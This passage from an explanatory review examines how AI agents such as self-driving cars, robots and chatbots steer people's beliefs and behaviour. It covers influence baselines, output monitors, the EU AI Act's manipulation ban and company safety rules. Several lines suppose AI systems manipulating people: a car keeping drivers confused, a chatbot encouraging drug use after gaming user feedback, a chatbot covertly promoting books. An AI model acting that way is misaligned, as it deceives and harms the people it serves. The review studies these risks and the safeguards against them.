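| Prepares for any possible move | 1.4% | 2.6 seconds |
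| Predicts the person but ignores its own influence | 1.5% | 2.5 seconds |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 1.9 seconds |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the next-best controller. A difference of four collisions in 1,000 trials could easily be chance. The collision rate was 1.8% with a person who never changed goal and rose to 3.8% with one who always chose whichever goal the robot seemed to be pursuing. SLIDE's predictions came from simulated people who followed a known rule, and no real person took part.

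People who learn may gradually stop behaving as predicted. The doctoral thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025) focuses on single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future research. A commuter who discovers over several weeks that the car always backs off could start to behave more like the person who went for the robot's object.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) extends the approach to language models, including one that advises a human driver. A monitor predicts whether the model's next output could lead to a failure, such as a crash or an empty bank account, and if so, replaces it with a safer one. In simulated driving and shopping, the monitor detected danger more reliably than filters that judge only the text, with no loss of task performance.

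These methods prevent only the failures that designers list. A car could keep a driver confused for months without entering an unsafe state. The monitor's fallback advice is meant to keep the driver as far as possible from a crash, but it doesn't have to be true. Designers could also list certain beliefs or preferences as failures, but they would first have to decide which ones.

### The missing baseline

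Several of these methods depend on an estimate of how a person would have changed without the agent, but they make that estimate differently. Path-specific objectives use a default policy, a forecast or a fixed state. The preference penalty uses starting preferences and a random recommender. Yang and colleagues compare their assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence uses a policy of doing nothing.

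None of these carries over easily to a car. A car can't safely drive at random, and there is no neutral way for it to do nothing at a merge, since waiting teaches the commuter that it waits. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the car will yield, and she learns by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. If the car yields on one morning in five, her estimate will be 0.30 on average after five mornings. How far the car has shifted it depends on the comparison:

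| Comparison car | Her average estimate with that car | Shift due to the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 0.84 | −0.54 |
| Yields half the time | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Yields one time in five | 0.30 | None |

Depending on the comparison used, the same car has changed her opinion a great deal or not at all. Treating her initial belief as fixed gives −0.20 here, but it would also attribute to the car anything she later learned from other drivers. More data can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on how people think a car should merge.

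MONA and SLIDE leave the judgement to the overseer or to whoever lists the unsafe states, rather than calculating such a baseline. Another option is to let people set the limits themselves. Andriella and colleagues note that settings a user chooses are potentially more transparent than changes a robot infers, though they take effort and can disadvantage people with less technical confidence. This could work well for the operator of a teaching arm, but the commuter can't change the settings of a car she happens to meet.

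### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some manipulative systems outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system breaks the main rule on manipulation only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
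- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, somebody takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must also materially distort behaviour, with significant harm. According to the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, harm can accumulate over time. That could matter for an agent that steers somebody a little each day.

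In its non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices (2025), the European Commission takes the view that a system can break the ban even if nobody designed it to manipulate, for example if it learned manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use because some users rewarded that behavior could therefore fall under the ban.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5, might not apply to a self-driving car merging into traffic. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI systems in products such as motor vehicles, and Article 5 is not among them. The car's planner is probably such a system, because it is a safety component of a vehicle that needs official approval. If so, vehicle safety law would have to deal with any manipulation.

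Even without that exception, an ordinary merge would probably not qualify, because the car moves in plain view and a delay of a few seconds is not significant harm. A car that deliberately kept drivers uncertain would come closer to qualifying, especially if the uncertainty made crashes more likely. A court would also need a baseline, since it would have to decide what the driver would otherwise have done.

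The teaching arm hides its exaggeration from the operator, which could count as deceptive. But it is meant to improve her decisions, and learning to steer well seems unlikely to cause significant harm. The Commission gives a similar example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and considers significant harm unlikely even if quitting causes some discomfort. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which would cover the arm in the laboratory.

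The harm condition excludes much successful steering. A chatbot that secretly promotes certain books can change what many customers buy while costing each of them only a few dollars. European consumer law fits that case better because it restricts hidden advertising without requiring significant harm.

### Company rules

AI companies have also written their own rules, mostly for language models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company responds to severe risks. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

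Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers everyday conversations as well as catastrophes. It tells Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and treats influence that a person would be upset to discover as a warning sign of manipulation. Checking for this sign resembles testing whether people still approve once they know how an agent changed them, except that the model has to predict their reaction beforehand. A driving planner such as BAIT couldn't apply this rule because it doesn't estimate what a driver would object to.
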